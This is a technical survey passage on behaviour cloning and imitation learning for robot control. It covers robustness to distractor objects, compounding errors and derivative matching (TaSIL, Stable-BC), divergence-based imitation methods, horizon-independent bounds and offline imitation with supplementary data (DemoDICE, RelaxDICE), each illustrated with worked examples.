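Christie and colleagues also trained diffusion policies for a real robot arm on three tasks: closing the lid of a coffee maker, stacking one cube on another, and pushing a pot into a marked area. A camera system measured the position of each object. The harder condition added an apple, an orange and a banana to the table, and their positions to the state. Each method had 20 trials per task and condition, so each figure below is an average over 60 trials. The nuclear result with three fruits was calculated from the averages in the paper.

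| Method | No fruit | Three fruits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear-norm penalty | 25% | 18% |
| InneR | 75% | 57% |

With the fruit on the table, InneR succeeded in 34 of 60 trials and plain cloning in 11. On the coffee maker task, Christie and colleagues also varied the number of fruits. Plain cloning's success rate fell from 75% with no fruit to 30% with three, while InneR's stayed between 60% and 80%. Across all trials with one to three fruits, InneR succeeded in 68% and the other two methods in 37% each.

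The gap is too large to be explained by chance differences between trials, but the study has other limits. The researchers were testing their own method. Their statistical tests compare trials, so they don't account for variation between training runs of the same method. The study compares InneR with only two simple penalties, and with only one of them on the robot. It doesn't compare InneR with SR²L, with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, or with networks that have a global Lipschitz limit.

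The data augmentation may have made the task harder for plain cloning. Each task had only 25 to 50 original demonstrations, so the training set also included copies in which the arm and all objects rotate together around the robot's base. In these copies the fruit always turns with the target, which could teach a policy to infer the target's direction from the fruit. InneR did better with the same data, but the gap might shrink if the copies moved the fruit separately.

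Christie and colleagues moved each object by 1 centimetre and recorded how far the commanded position of the gripper shifted. InneR responded 15% to 19% less to the fruit than plain cloning did. The ratio of task-object response to fruit response rose from 7.2 to 8.4 for the coffee maker, from 5.1 to 6.5 for stacking and from 7.6 to 8.1 for pushing. These changes are surprisingly small given that the success rate tripled. Small errors may accumulate over a run until the gripper misses, or the average over many states may hide a few where plain cloning reacts strongly to the fruit.

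### Moved objects and misread ones

Moving a banana is a different kind of perturbation from the bounded sensor errors that the Lipschitz methods address. The banana may move a long way, and the camera records its new position correctly, but the right action stays the same. A policy can be robust to this change by not using the banana's position. It can't handle errors in its target's position that way, because it needs that position to do the task.

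In the lane example, InneR would ideally produce the policy −0.5x, which ignores the sign. A misreading of 0.1 metres in the offset would change its steering by 0.05, as before. A tighter Lipschitz limit would reduce this change, but it would also weaken the correction when the car really is off centre.

Christie and colleagues ran one test with sensor noise. On the coffee maker task with three fruits, they added random errors to all measured object positions at every control step, with ten trials per method and noise level. At a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, InneR succeeded in five trials, the nuclear penalty in four and plain cloning in two. At 1.5 millimetres, they succeeded in four, three and one, and at 2 millimetres both InneR and the nuclear penalty failed. The nuclear penalty beat plain cloning by two trials at both 1 and 1.5 millimetres, as one would expect if lower sensitivity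 helps against misreadings, but a difference of two in ten trials is weak evidence. The noise was Gaussian, so it was unbounded and not chosen by an adversary.

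## Matching the expert's derivatives to limit compounding errors

Penalties on local sensitivity shrink the clone's response to small changes in the state, regardless of how the expert would respond. This can help against errors in the measured state, but it doesn't stop drift. A car that has actually left its demonstrated path needs the expert's correction, in the right direction and with roughly the right strength.

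### The slope of the error

A calmer lane-keeping expert, −0.3x, leaves 0.7 of any offset after each step. If the car starts exactly on the centre line in every demonstration, the recordings contain only the state 0 and the action 0. The policy +0.1x fits these recordings perfectly, but it multiplies any offset by 1.1 at each step. If a gust of wind moves the car by 1 millimetre, the car will be more than 1 metre off centre after 73 steps under this policy. The expert would have removed 97% of the offset in ten steps.

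Let Δ(x) = π̂(x) − π\*(x) be the error of the clone π̂ relative to the expert π\*. In this example Δ(x) = 0.4x, which is zero at the only recorded state but has a slope of 0.4. This slope adds to the expert's closed-loop factor of 0.7, so the clone's closed loop multiplies offsets by 1.1 at each step and they grow. With an error slope of less than 0.3 in size, offsets would still have shrunk.

The problem here depends on the Lipschitz constant of Δ. It can't be detected from the clone's Lipschitz constant, which is 0.1, lower than the expert's 0.3. Limiting the clone's constant to α only bounds the constant of Δ by α + α\*, the sum that appears in the finite-sample guarantee of Al Makdah and colleagues.

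The error slope also determines how far an error at the recorded state can push the car off centre. Suppose the clone's action on the centre line is wrong by 0.01 metres. With an error slope of 0, the car settles at most 0.01/0.3 = 0.033 metres off centre. With a slope of 0.2, the maximum rises to 0.01/(0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1 metres, and with a slope of 0.3 or more, the offset can grow without limit.

### Adding derivatives to the loss

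Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, train the clone to match the expert's slopes as well as its actions. The name stands for Taylor Series Imitation Learning. The loss is

average over demonstrations of Σₜ [λ₀‖Δ(xₜ)‖ + λ₁‖∂Δ(xₜ)‖ + … + λₚ‖∂ᵖΔ(xₜ)‖],

where ∂ʲΔ contains all j-th derivatives of the error with respect to the state, and the λs are weights. With p = 0 this is ordinary cloning. With p = 1 the loss also contains the difference between the clone's Jacobian and the expert's. In the lane example, the policy +0.1x then has a loss of 0.4λ₁ per step, and only a slope of −0.3 brings the loss to zero.

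To analyse this loss, Pfrommer and colleagues write the clone's action at x as π\*(x) + Δ(x), so a run of the clone is a run of the expert with a disturbance Δ added to every action. How far the clone strays then depends on how well the expert's closed loop absorbs disturbances.

The expert must be incrementally input-to-state stable. This means that if two runs of the expert start from the same state, one undisturbed and the other with a disturbance of at most d added to each action, the distance between them never exceeds γ(d), where the gain function γ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero. If the runs start from different states, the definition allows an extra distance, which must shrink over time. For the expert −0.3x, the gain is γ(d) = d/0.3.

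If the clone's error is at most γ⁻¹(ε) everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the expert's run, the clone cannot leave the tube. While it has stayed inside, every disturbance so far has been at most γ⁻¹(ε), so its next state is within γ(γ⁻¹(ε)) = ε of the expert's. In the lane example, γ⁻¹(ε) = 0.3ε. An error that is zero on the centre line and has a slope below 0.3 stays within this bound, but one with slope 0.4 exceeds it at the edge of every tube, however narrow.

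### How many derivatives to match

The recordings lie along the middle of the tube, but the condition applies to the whole tube. If the clone matches the expert's actions and their first p derivatives along the middle, Taylor's theorem limits the error at distance x from the middle to a multiple of xᵖ⁺¹. For a narrow enough tube, this bound has to be smaller than γ⁻¹(x). If γ(d) is proportional to dᵛ, then γ⁻¹(x) is proportional to x^(1/v), and the requirement becomes p + 1 > 1/v.

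| Gain for small disturbances | Derivatives that suffice |
|---|---|
| proportional to d² | none, ordinary cloning is enough |
| proportional to d | first |
| proportional to √d | first and second |

Most physical systems do not meet the condition in the first row. A small disturbance d of the action moves their next state by an amount proportional to d, so the gain cannot shrink faster than d. Ordinary cloning has a guarantee only where small errors in the action have almost no effect. The second row covers systems that return to their path exponentially fast, such as the one in the lane example.

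For a linear gain γ(d) = Cd and p = 1, the theorem guarantees that the clone stays within 4C times its largest error in action or slope along the expert's run, provided these errors are small enough. In the lane example, 4C is 13.3. If neither policy's second derivative exceeds 1, the errors must be at most 0.011, which keeps the clone within 0.15 metres of the expert. This limit is stricter than necessary, since an action error of 0.01 with a slope error of 0.05 fails the theorem's condition but satisfies the tube condition with a radius of 0.1 metres.

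The theorem's bound doesn't grow with the length of the task, unlike the eT² bound for ordinary cloning. If some policy in the learner's class matches the expert exactly and the gain is linear, the bound also leads to an estimate that the learner needs on the order of 1/(εδ) demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, to stay within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. Only the rate is informative, because the proof multiplies it by the number of network weights and by a constant shown only to be below a million.

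In 2022 Pfrommer and colleagues tested the theory on a system with ten state variables and ten action components, designed so that the expert's gain was 5dᵛ. They varied v from 0.05 to 3. Performance began to deteriorate around the thresholds the theory predicts, which are v = 1 for ordinary cloning, 1/2 when matching first derivatives and 1/3 when matching first and second derivatives.

They also matched first derivatives in simulated walking and running tasks, including Walker2D and Humanoid, with runs of 300 steps and five random seeds. On the hard tasks, clones trained this way needed far fewer demonstrations than ordinary clones. They nearly matched or beat two methods that collect extra data: DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the clone reaches, and DART, which disturbs the expert during recording so that the data include recoveries. The theorem assumes smooth policies,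 so it doesn't formally cover these tests, in which the expert networks used ReLU activations, whose slope changes abruptly.

### Where the derivatives come from

The experts in these tests were neural networks, so software could compute their Jacobians exactly. A human driver can't supply a Jacobian. One substitute is to ask the expert what it would do in a slightly shifted state and divide the change in action by the shift. At every recorded state, a full Jacobian takes one such query per state variable, which is 17 for Walker2D and 376 for Humanoid. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with approximate derivatives if the clone's errors are correspondingly smaller, and they report that approximate derivatives gave results comparable to those with exact Jacobians.

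This requires querying the expert at states it never visited, which goes beyond strict behaviour cloning. Comparing neighbouring recorded states gives slopes without further queries, but only in directions in which the recordings vary, and the recordings in the lane example don't vary at all.

### Making the clone's own closed loop stable

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) trains the clone so that, in closed loop, nearby states move towards the demonstrated ones. This requires a model of the dynamics but no derivatives from the expert.

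The method divides the state into the robot's part x and the environment's part y. In air hockey, for example, x is the position of the paddle and y describes the puck. The policy chooses its action u from both x and y. Time is continuous, with dx/dt = f(x, u) for the robot and dy/dt = g(x, y, u) for the environment. Let z be a small gap between the current state and a demonstrated one. To first order it changes as dz/dt = Az, where A has the rows

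(fₓ + fᵤπ̂ₓ, fᵤπ̂_y) and (gₓ + gᵤπ̂ₓ, g_y + gᵤπ̂_y),

and subscripts denote derivatives. If A is constant, the gap shrinks to zero when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The training loss therefore penalises positive real parts:

sum over the data of [‖u − π̂(x, y)‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, Re σᵢ)],

where the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. In a continuous-time version of the lane example, with dx/dt = u, A is simply the slope of the clone. The policy +0.1x has a penalty of 0.1λ, and any policy with a negative slope has none. The penalty gives the correction the right sign but doesn't set its strength.

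Computing all of A requires models of both the robot and the environment. Without the environment model g, only the first row is available, so the method penalises the eigenvalues of that row's first block, A₁, and the norm of its second block, A₂. A small A₂ limits how far an unfamiliar environment can push the robot from its intended path, but it also weakens the robot's response to the puck it has to hit. The penalty weights therefore have to balance stability against copying the expert.

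For this version, Mehta and colleagues assume that the environment stays within distance ε of one in the training data. They bound the robot's own gap at time t, once the effect of its initial gap has died out, by

‖A₂‖ε (e^(‖A₁‖t) − 1)/‖A₁‖.

This bound grows exponentially even when A₁ is stable, because the proof replaces A₁ with its norm, which discards its sign. For A₁ = −1 and t = 10, the bound is 22,025‖A₂‖ε. Solving the equation directly gives a bound of ‖A₂‖ε, which is much stronger support for the method.

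Negative eigenvalues also don't guarantee that a gap stays small, so the penalty is a sensible heuristic but not a certificate. The matrix A changes along a demonstrated path, and a system with a changing A can diverge even if the eigenvalues are negative at every moment. Even with a constant A, a gap can grow a lot before it shrinks. For example, if A has the rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, but a gap of 1 in the second variable produces a gap of 3.7 in the first after one unit of time.

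In 2024 Mehta and colleagues had ten people teach a robot arm to bounce a puck off the far side of an air-hockey table, for about two and a half minutes each. They trained policies on 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data. With each amount, Stable-BC made more successful hits in a row than ordinary behaviour cloning, and its movements changed direction less often. With 20 minutes of data pooled from all ten people, both methods made about the same number of hits, so Stable-BC's penalty mainly reduced the amount of data needed.

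The action in this task was the paddle's velocity, so A₁ and A₂ were the clone's Jacobians with respect to the paddle and the puck. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the eigenvalue penalty from that of shrinking the response to the puck.

A simulated drone flight past seven obstacles tests the eigenvalue penalty more cleanly, because Stable-BC used a full model there. With few demonstrations and random noise added to its actions, the drone succeeded more often under Stable-BC than under ordinary cloning or DART. In a simulated road crossing, Stable-BC also had lower costs than ordinary cloning when the other driver ignored the robot's car or the car started outside the training region.

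### Adding a layer against outside disturbances

Even a clone that copies the expert's slopes perfectly will handle a crosswind no better than the expert. If the wind pushes the car 0.05 metres sideways at every step, an expert that steers by −0.3x settles 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.17 metres off centre. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, a conference paper from January 2026, therefore combines TaSIL with an adaptive controller called L1-DRAC in a layered architecture, where TaSIL supplies the main action and L1-DRAC adds a correction.

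Adaptive controllers of this type predict the next state from a model and the action they have just applied. They treat the difference between the predicted and measured states as a disturbance, filter out its fast variations, and compensate for the rest in the next action. In the crosswind, the predicted position is x + u and the measured position is 0.05 metres further over, so the controller soon steers 0.05 metres the other way.

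The controller does not correct the clone's own mistakes, because the prediction already includes whatever action the clone chose, so the design needs both layers. The controller also misses a constant sensor error in the lane example. If every reading is off by d, the reported position x + d changes by exactly u at each step, as the model predicts.

The adaptive layer needs no training and leaves TaSIL's training unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* claims sample-independent certificates for the combined controller, but the TaSIL layer still needs a stable expert and the expert's derivatives. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (July 2026) keeps the two-part action but changes the training to account for uncertain dynamics and safety requirements.

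### When recordings cannot reveal the slope

A few demonstrations from off-centre starts would fix the lane example. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that more demonstrations of the same kind may never reveal the slope.

They consider a smooth, deterministic expert and a system that is exponentially stable both on its own and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance dies out quickly. The learner knows neither the dynamics nor the expert's derivatives, and it cannot interact with the system. Its policy must depend only on the current state. The policy's average action must vary smoothly with the state, with Lipschitz constant L and second derivatives of at most M, and any noise must have the same distribution in every state.

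Under these conditions there are families of tasks in which n demonstrations are enough to bring the error on the expert's states down to order εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as n grows. But for every learning method of this kind, some task in the family has an expected execution error over H steps of at least

c · min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)},

where c does not depend on n or H. The factor 1.05ᴴ is 132 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result covers offline reinforcement learning too, even if the learner knows the cost it should minimise.

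A Lipschitz limit on the clone does not protect against compounding errors, because it keeps the policy in the class the theorem covers. Smaller values of L and M also raise the cap 1/(ML²).

The theorem is consistent with the eT² bound of Ross and Bagnell, in which e is the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's. With continuous actions, a clone can come very close to the expert's action everywhere and still almost never match it exactly, in which case e is 1 and the bound permits any loss.

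The core of the proof is a pair of systems. With one choice of its parameter, they are

System 1: x₁′ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂′ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

System 2: x₁′ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂′ = 0.2x₂ + u₂.

Both systems return to zero without any control. The expert for system 1 chooses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁. The expert for system 2 chooses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0. If a run starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ remains zero and both experts choose u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, so the recordings look identical.

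Near zero, a smooth clone that copies these recordings has u₁ ≈ ax₁ − 0.6x₂, where the recordings don't determine the slope a. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. The first system is stable only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so an offset of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Copying −0.6x₂ cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁, which had kept system 1 stable.

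The first offset comes from a separate region where half the runs start. There the expert's action is a complicated function of the state and takes the system exactly to zero in one step. The clone has to estimate this function, so it misses zero slightly, giving x₁ ≠ 0. More demonstrations make this offset smaller, but they don't show how the expert would respond to it, because the expert never has an offset.

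### Ways out

Each of the positive results relies on information that the learner lacks here. TaSIL uses the expert's derivatives, which show whether a should be −1.4 or 0.9. The full version of Stable-BC uses the dynamics, and these determine which values of a are stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the clone's closed loop is exponentially stable, its execution error is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, whatever the length of the task. The version of Stable-BC without an environment model has to assume instead that the environment stays close to the training data. The bound of Maran and colleagues still holds, but it contains the Lipschitz constant of the clone's Q-function, which can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

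Better recordings can also limit compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of ordinary cloning grows only linearly with H if the expert's states are spread over a region in every direction, for instance because noise disturbs its actions. A smooth error that is small throughout a region must also have a small slope there, so spread-out data can replace derivative matching. Al Makdah and colleagues assume a strong form of this spread, with recordings that start everywhere in the ball.

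The remaining ways around the theorem use a less simple policy. The clone could choose between the slopes −1.4 and 0.9 by tossing a coin at every step. In either system, one slope removes the offset at once and the other multiplies its size by 2.3. A long run of wrong choices is unlikely, so for an initial offset of 0.001 the expected offset, capped at 1, never exceeds about 0.003. The theorem doesn't cover this policy because its noise depends on the state. Alternating between the two slopes removes the offset within two steps. A policy with memory can instead identify the system from one observed step. A deterministic policy without memory can also succeed, but only if its slope switches back and forth ever more rapidly near zero.

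Some popular robot-learning methods have similar features. Diffusion policies produce noise that depends on the state. Action chunking carries out several predicted actions before observing the state again, which gives the system's stability time to damp errors. In 2025 Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built from their proof. The execution error of ordinary cloning increased during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further.

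Random actions beat every trained policy in this test because the system returns to zero by itself and the score measured only the offset in x₁. The simulation supports the explanation of how errors compound, but it can't show how often real tasks have this structure.

If the system is unstable without control, a more complex policy is not always enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some families of such tasks, no policy can avoid an error of order min{2ᴴεₙ, 1}, even if it is randomised or has memory. Their proof requires at least 43 state variables for a task of 100 steps. Spread-out recordings still help, because their guarantee only requires the system to be stable under the expert's control.

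## Choosing the divergence between learner and expert

The methods so far compare a clone with its expert one state at a time. Another approach compares whole runs. It treats the expert's behaviour and the clone's as two probability distributions and trains the clone to bring its distribution closer to the expert's. In 2019 Ke and colleagues showed that several well-known methods, including ordinary behaviour cloning, do this with different f-divergences. The choice of divergence determines what data the clone needs for training and what it does when it can't copy the expert exactly.

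### Why cloning needs only the expert's runs

A trajectory τ is the full record of a run, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T. A policy π produces it with probability

p_π(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_T|s_T).

The expert's probability p_E(τ) has the same form, with the same starting and transition probabilities. These cancel in the ratio, leaving only the policies:

p_E(τ)/p_π(τ) = product over t of π_E(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ).

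The forward KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the expert's runs:

KL(p_E ‖ p_π) = T · E over s from d_E and a from π_E(·|s) of [log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)],

where d_E now gives all T steps equal weight. The learner can change only the last term. Minimising the forward KL therefore means giving the recorded actions the highest possible average log probability, which is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. This takes no knowledge of the dynamics and no runs by the learner. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, it is the same as minimising the squared error. (The derivation by Ke and colleagues omits the factor T, which doesn't affect the best policy but does affect the bounds below.)

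The reverse KL divergence exchanges the two distributions:

KL(p_π ‖ p_E) = T · E over s from d_π and a from π(·|s) of [log π(a|s) − log π_E(a|s)].

The dynamics cancel here too, but the average is over states that the learner visits. Computing it requires running the learner and knowing how likely the expert is to take the same actions in those states. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two distributions with their equal mixture, so it also requires running the learner. A method that minimises either divergence is therefore no longer behaviour cloning.

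Without access to the expert's probabilities, the learner has to estimate the divergence from samples. For any function φ,

D_f(P ‖ Q) ≥ E over x from P of φ(x) − E over x from Q of f\*(φ(x)),

where f\*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. Ke and colleagues train one network to make the right-hand side as large as possible, using state-action pairs from the expert as P and from the learner as Q. They alternate this with updates that change the policy to make it smaller. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this is generative adversarial imitation learning without its entropy term.

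The estimate is a lower bound because the network may not find the best φ, and because comparing state-action pairs instead of trajectories discards the order of the pairs. The true divergence may therefore be large even when the estimate is small.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle straight ahead, and the expert steers 1 metre left or right with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres around each. The expert's action distribution has two peaks, or modes. The clone's policy is a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation, so it can't match both.

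| Clone's average action | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0, straight at the obstacle | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| 1 metre to the right | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The forward KL is lowest for the clone that hits the obstacle. It heavily penalises a clone that gives a low probability to something the expert does, so it heavily penalises always going right, because the expert sometimes goes left. The reverse KL averages over the clone's own actions, so it penalises actions that the expert rarely takes. Always going right gives a reverse KL of only log 2, or 0.69, because the expert goes right half the time.

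The problem comes from combining the forward KL with a policy class that is too simple. A policy with two peaks could copy the expert exactly, making both divergences zero. This is one reason to clone with diffusion policies, which can represent several modes.

Ke and colleagues tested the difference in two small tasks. In one, the expert chooses between actions a and b with equal probability and never takes action c. Of the learner's three possible policies, A always takes a, B always takes b, and M takes a and b with probability ε₀ each and c otherwise. When Ke and colleagues computed the divergences exactly, the reverse KL selected a policy that copies one mode, while the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence selected M. A direct calculation shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence favours M only when ε₀ is above 0.25, which means that M takes c less than half the time.

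The other task was a three-by-three grid in which the expert goes around an undesirable central square on either side. Again, of the three divergences, only the reverse KL led the learner to pick one of the expert's routes. The results were similar when the learner had to estimate the divergences from samples.

Ke and colleagues also compared the reverse KL with Jensen–Shannon on six simulated robots. The reverse KL reached a higher reward on three of them and about the same on the other three. These tests are weak evidence of how the two divergences handle multiple modes, because the experts were trained by reinforcement learning and had only one mode. Training kept getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues added the true reward, which an imitation learner normally can't access, to the learner's objective with a weight of 0.2.

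*f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence along with the policy. In six simulated control tasks, it learned better policies from less data than methods that fix the divergence in advance.

### Matching actions or matching states

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) independently reached a similar view in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. They asked why adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are scarce, even though both recover the expert exactly at their optimum. The methods differ in the direction of the divergence and in whether they compare the states the two policies visit.

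| Method | Divergence it minimises | Needs runs by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Forward KL between actions, on the expert's states | No |
| DAgger | Forward KL between actions, on states from earlier rounds | Yes, with expert labels |
| Generative adversarial imitation | Jensen–Shannon between state-action distributions, with an entropy term | Yes |
| AIRL, a related adversarial method | Reverse KL between state-action distributions | Yes |
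| FAIRL | Forward KL between state-action distributions | Yes |

Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL to separate the two explanations. It uses the forward KL, as behaviour cloning does, but compares states as well as actions. Its objective splits into two parts:

KL(d_E(s, a) ‖ d_π(s, a)) = KL(d_E(s) ‖ d_π(s)) + E over s from d_E of KL(π_E(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

The last term is the behaviour cloning objective. The other term measures drift in the visited states, which cloning controls only indirectly. The left-hand side can't exceed the KL between trajectories, which is T times the last term, so the drift term can be up to T − 1 times as large as the cloning term. In a 100-step task, a small error in the actions can accompany a difference in visited states up to 99 times as large.

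Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded from their 2019 simulations that matching the expert's states contributes most to the advantage of adversarial methods. This is discouraging for someone with only recordings, because matching states requires running the learner. The direction of the KL divergence may still matter a great deal when the expert has several distinct solutions, as in the small tasks of Ke and colleagues.

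### From a divergence to a bound on the return

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the return of a run without discounting is between 0 and T. The expected returns of two policies then differ by at most T times the total variation between their trajectory distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so

expert's return − clone's return ≤ T · √(KL(p_E ‖ p_π)/2) = T · √(Tk/2),

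where k is the average KL per step on the expert's states. With T = 100 and k = 0.0001, the KL between trajectories is 0.01, its half has a square root of 0.071, and the clone loses at most about 7 out of 100. For 200 steps with the same k, the bound is 20 out of 200. It becomes uninformative when Tk reaches 2, which for 100 steps means k = 0.02.

A KL of 0.0001 per step is a strict requirement. If the expert and the clone are Gaussian policies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, their average actions may differ by only about 1.4 millimetres. The requirement is also hard to verify from recordings, because the logarithmic loss equals the KL plus the expert's own entropy, which is usually unknown.

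When the expert is deterministic and its actions are discrete, its entropy is zero and the bound doesn't need the square root. Let m be the probability that the clone would repeat every action in a given run of the expert. The chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − m, which is at most −log m, and the average of −log m over the expert's runs equals the forward KL. The loss of return is therefore at most T times the KL, or 1 out of 100 in the example instead of 7. Since the KL is Tk, this bound is kT², the same quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell found.

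### When the length of the task drops out

Quadratic growth follows from holding the error per step fixed as the task length T increases. But a longer demonstration also contains more information about the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses this to obtain a bound that doesn't depend explicitly on T.

The simplest case is when all the candidate policies are deterministic and the expert is one of them. If a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere in at least a fraction x of runs, it is consistent with n demonstrations with probability at most (1 − x)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−xn). If there are |Π| candidates, then with probability 1 − δ every candidate that fits all the data disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/n of runs. The length of a run does not appear in this bound, because a policy that errs once per run is ruled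 out as quickly as one that errs at every step.

For candidates that assign probabilities to actions, Foster and colleagues measure the gap with the squared Hellinger distance, the f-divergence with f(u) = (√u − 1)²:

H²(P, Q) = sum over x of (√p(x) − √q(x))².

It is never more than 2, whereas the KL is infinite if the clone gives zero probability to something the expert does only rarely. If the expert is deterministic and every run's return lies between 0 and R, they prove

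expert's return − clone's return ≤ 4R · H²(p_π, p_E).

The proof uses the fact that the expert and the clone produce the same trajectory until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever policy chooses the actions, so an error measured on the expert's states is no larger on the clone's own states.

Cloning with the logarithmic loss chooses the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely. Standard results for such estimates then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

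expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 14% of R for a task of any length. If every step has its own reward, so that R = T, the loss grows linearly with T rather than quadratically. Foster and colleagues also show that no method can do better than order T/n in general, even if it can query the expert while it acts.

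The new result requires the class of candidate policies to contain the expert, although an extension allows for some mismatch. The size of the class must also not grow with T, which holds when the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the policy can follow a separate rule at each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which has a factor of T², therefore does not contradict the new result. When the expert acts randomly, the loss in general shrinks only as 1/√n, and with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T².

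The recorded behaviour must also come from the expert that the clone should match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings in which a random action replaces the expert's with probability η at each step. It proves that a learner with only these recordings may need exponentially many of them to match the clean expert once η exceeds roughly 1/T. For example, with η = 0.05 and T = 100 steps, only 0.6% of demonstrations contain no random action. Asking the noisy expert for actions in states that the learner visits avoids the exponential growth. In the paper's June 2026 experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, methods that query the expert in this way clearly beat offline cloning when the expert was noisy.

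A more serious limit for robotics is that the theorem gives no useful bound for deterministic policies with continuous actions. As with the eT² bound, a clone whose actions are very close to the expert's but not identical counts as wrong at every step. The squared Hellinger distance is then 2, and the bound is 8R, although the clone can lose at most R. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for this setting.

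In 2024 Foster and colleagues tested behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss on Walker2D and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the total reward to be independent of the task's length. The gap in return between learner and expert did not grow with the task's length in either one. Walker2D has continuous actions, so errors evidently don't compound badly in every continuous-action task.

### Staying close to a second data set

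An engineer may have a handful of expert demonstrations and a large collection of other recordings of unknown quality. Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE* (2022), use the second collection to make up for the small number of situations that the expert's data cover. Let d be the stationary distribution of the learner over states and actions, d_E that of the expert, and d_U the distribution of the other recordings. DemoDICE chooses d to maximise

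−KL(d ‖ d_E) − α · KL(d ‖ d_U)

subject to the Bellman flow constraint. The weight α determines how strongly d is held to the supplementary data.

Both terms average over the learner's distribution, as the reverse KL does, yet the method needs no runs by the learner. It writes d as w · d_U, where w(s, a) is a weight on each recorded pair, so averages over d become weighted averages over the recordings. A classifier trained to tell the two data sets apart supplies the ratio d_E/d_U. The flow constraint gets a multiplier v(s) for each state, which the recorded transitions are enough to estimate. For given multipliers, the best weight has a simple formula:

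w = exp(e/(1 + α) − 1), where e = log(d_E/d_U) + γ · (average of v at the next state) − v(s).

This leaves one minimisation over v instead of unstable adversarial training of two networks. The resulting algorithm, as described in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026), trains the classifier, then fits v with a network, and then clones the recorded actions, weighted by w. According to *CEIL* (2023), a related method, SMODICE, compares only the learner's states with the expert's and uses an f-divergence to stay close to the other recordings.

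Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, object that the second KL term pulls the learner towards bad data. Suppose there are only two state-action pairs, one good and one bad, and ignore the flow constraint. The expert spends 90% of its time on the good pair, which makes up only 10% of the supplementary data. The following shares then maximise DemoDICE's objective.

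| α | Learner's share of the good pair |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 50% |

A small α reduces the bias, but it also weakens the protection against straying into situations with no data. Yu and colleagues therefore penalise the learner only where d exceeds d_U by more than a factor β. They take a strictly convex f and replace the part below β with a straight line:

f̃(u) = f′(β)(u − 1) for u < β,

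f̃(u) = f(u) − f(β) + f′(β)(β − 1) for u ≥ β.

If the ratio d/d_U never exceeds β, only the straight line applies. The ratio averages to 1 under d_U, so u − 1 averages to zero and there is no penalty. If the ratio exceeds β anywhere, the penalty is positive. In the example, the expert's ratio on the good pair is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so with β = 9 the learner can match the expert's 90% without penalty, whatever the value of α.

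Yu and colleagues prove in general that the optimal policy incurs no penalty if β is at least the largest ratio of that policy's distribution to d_U. This requires the supplementary data to cover everything the optimal policy does. The result does not bound the return, because many bad policies also incur no penalty. The largest ratio is unknown in practice, so their method, RelaxDICE, estimates it from the classifier during training.

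They tested the method in 2023 on four simulated walking robots and two tasks with a robotic hand. For each walking robot, the learner had one expert trajectory and a supplementary set with 5 to 20 random transitions for every expert one. The scores below are averages over all the mixtures tested for each task, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The corrected version of RelaxDICE first reweights the supplementary data to resemble the expert's.

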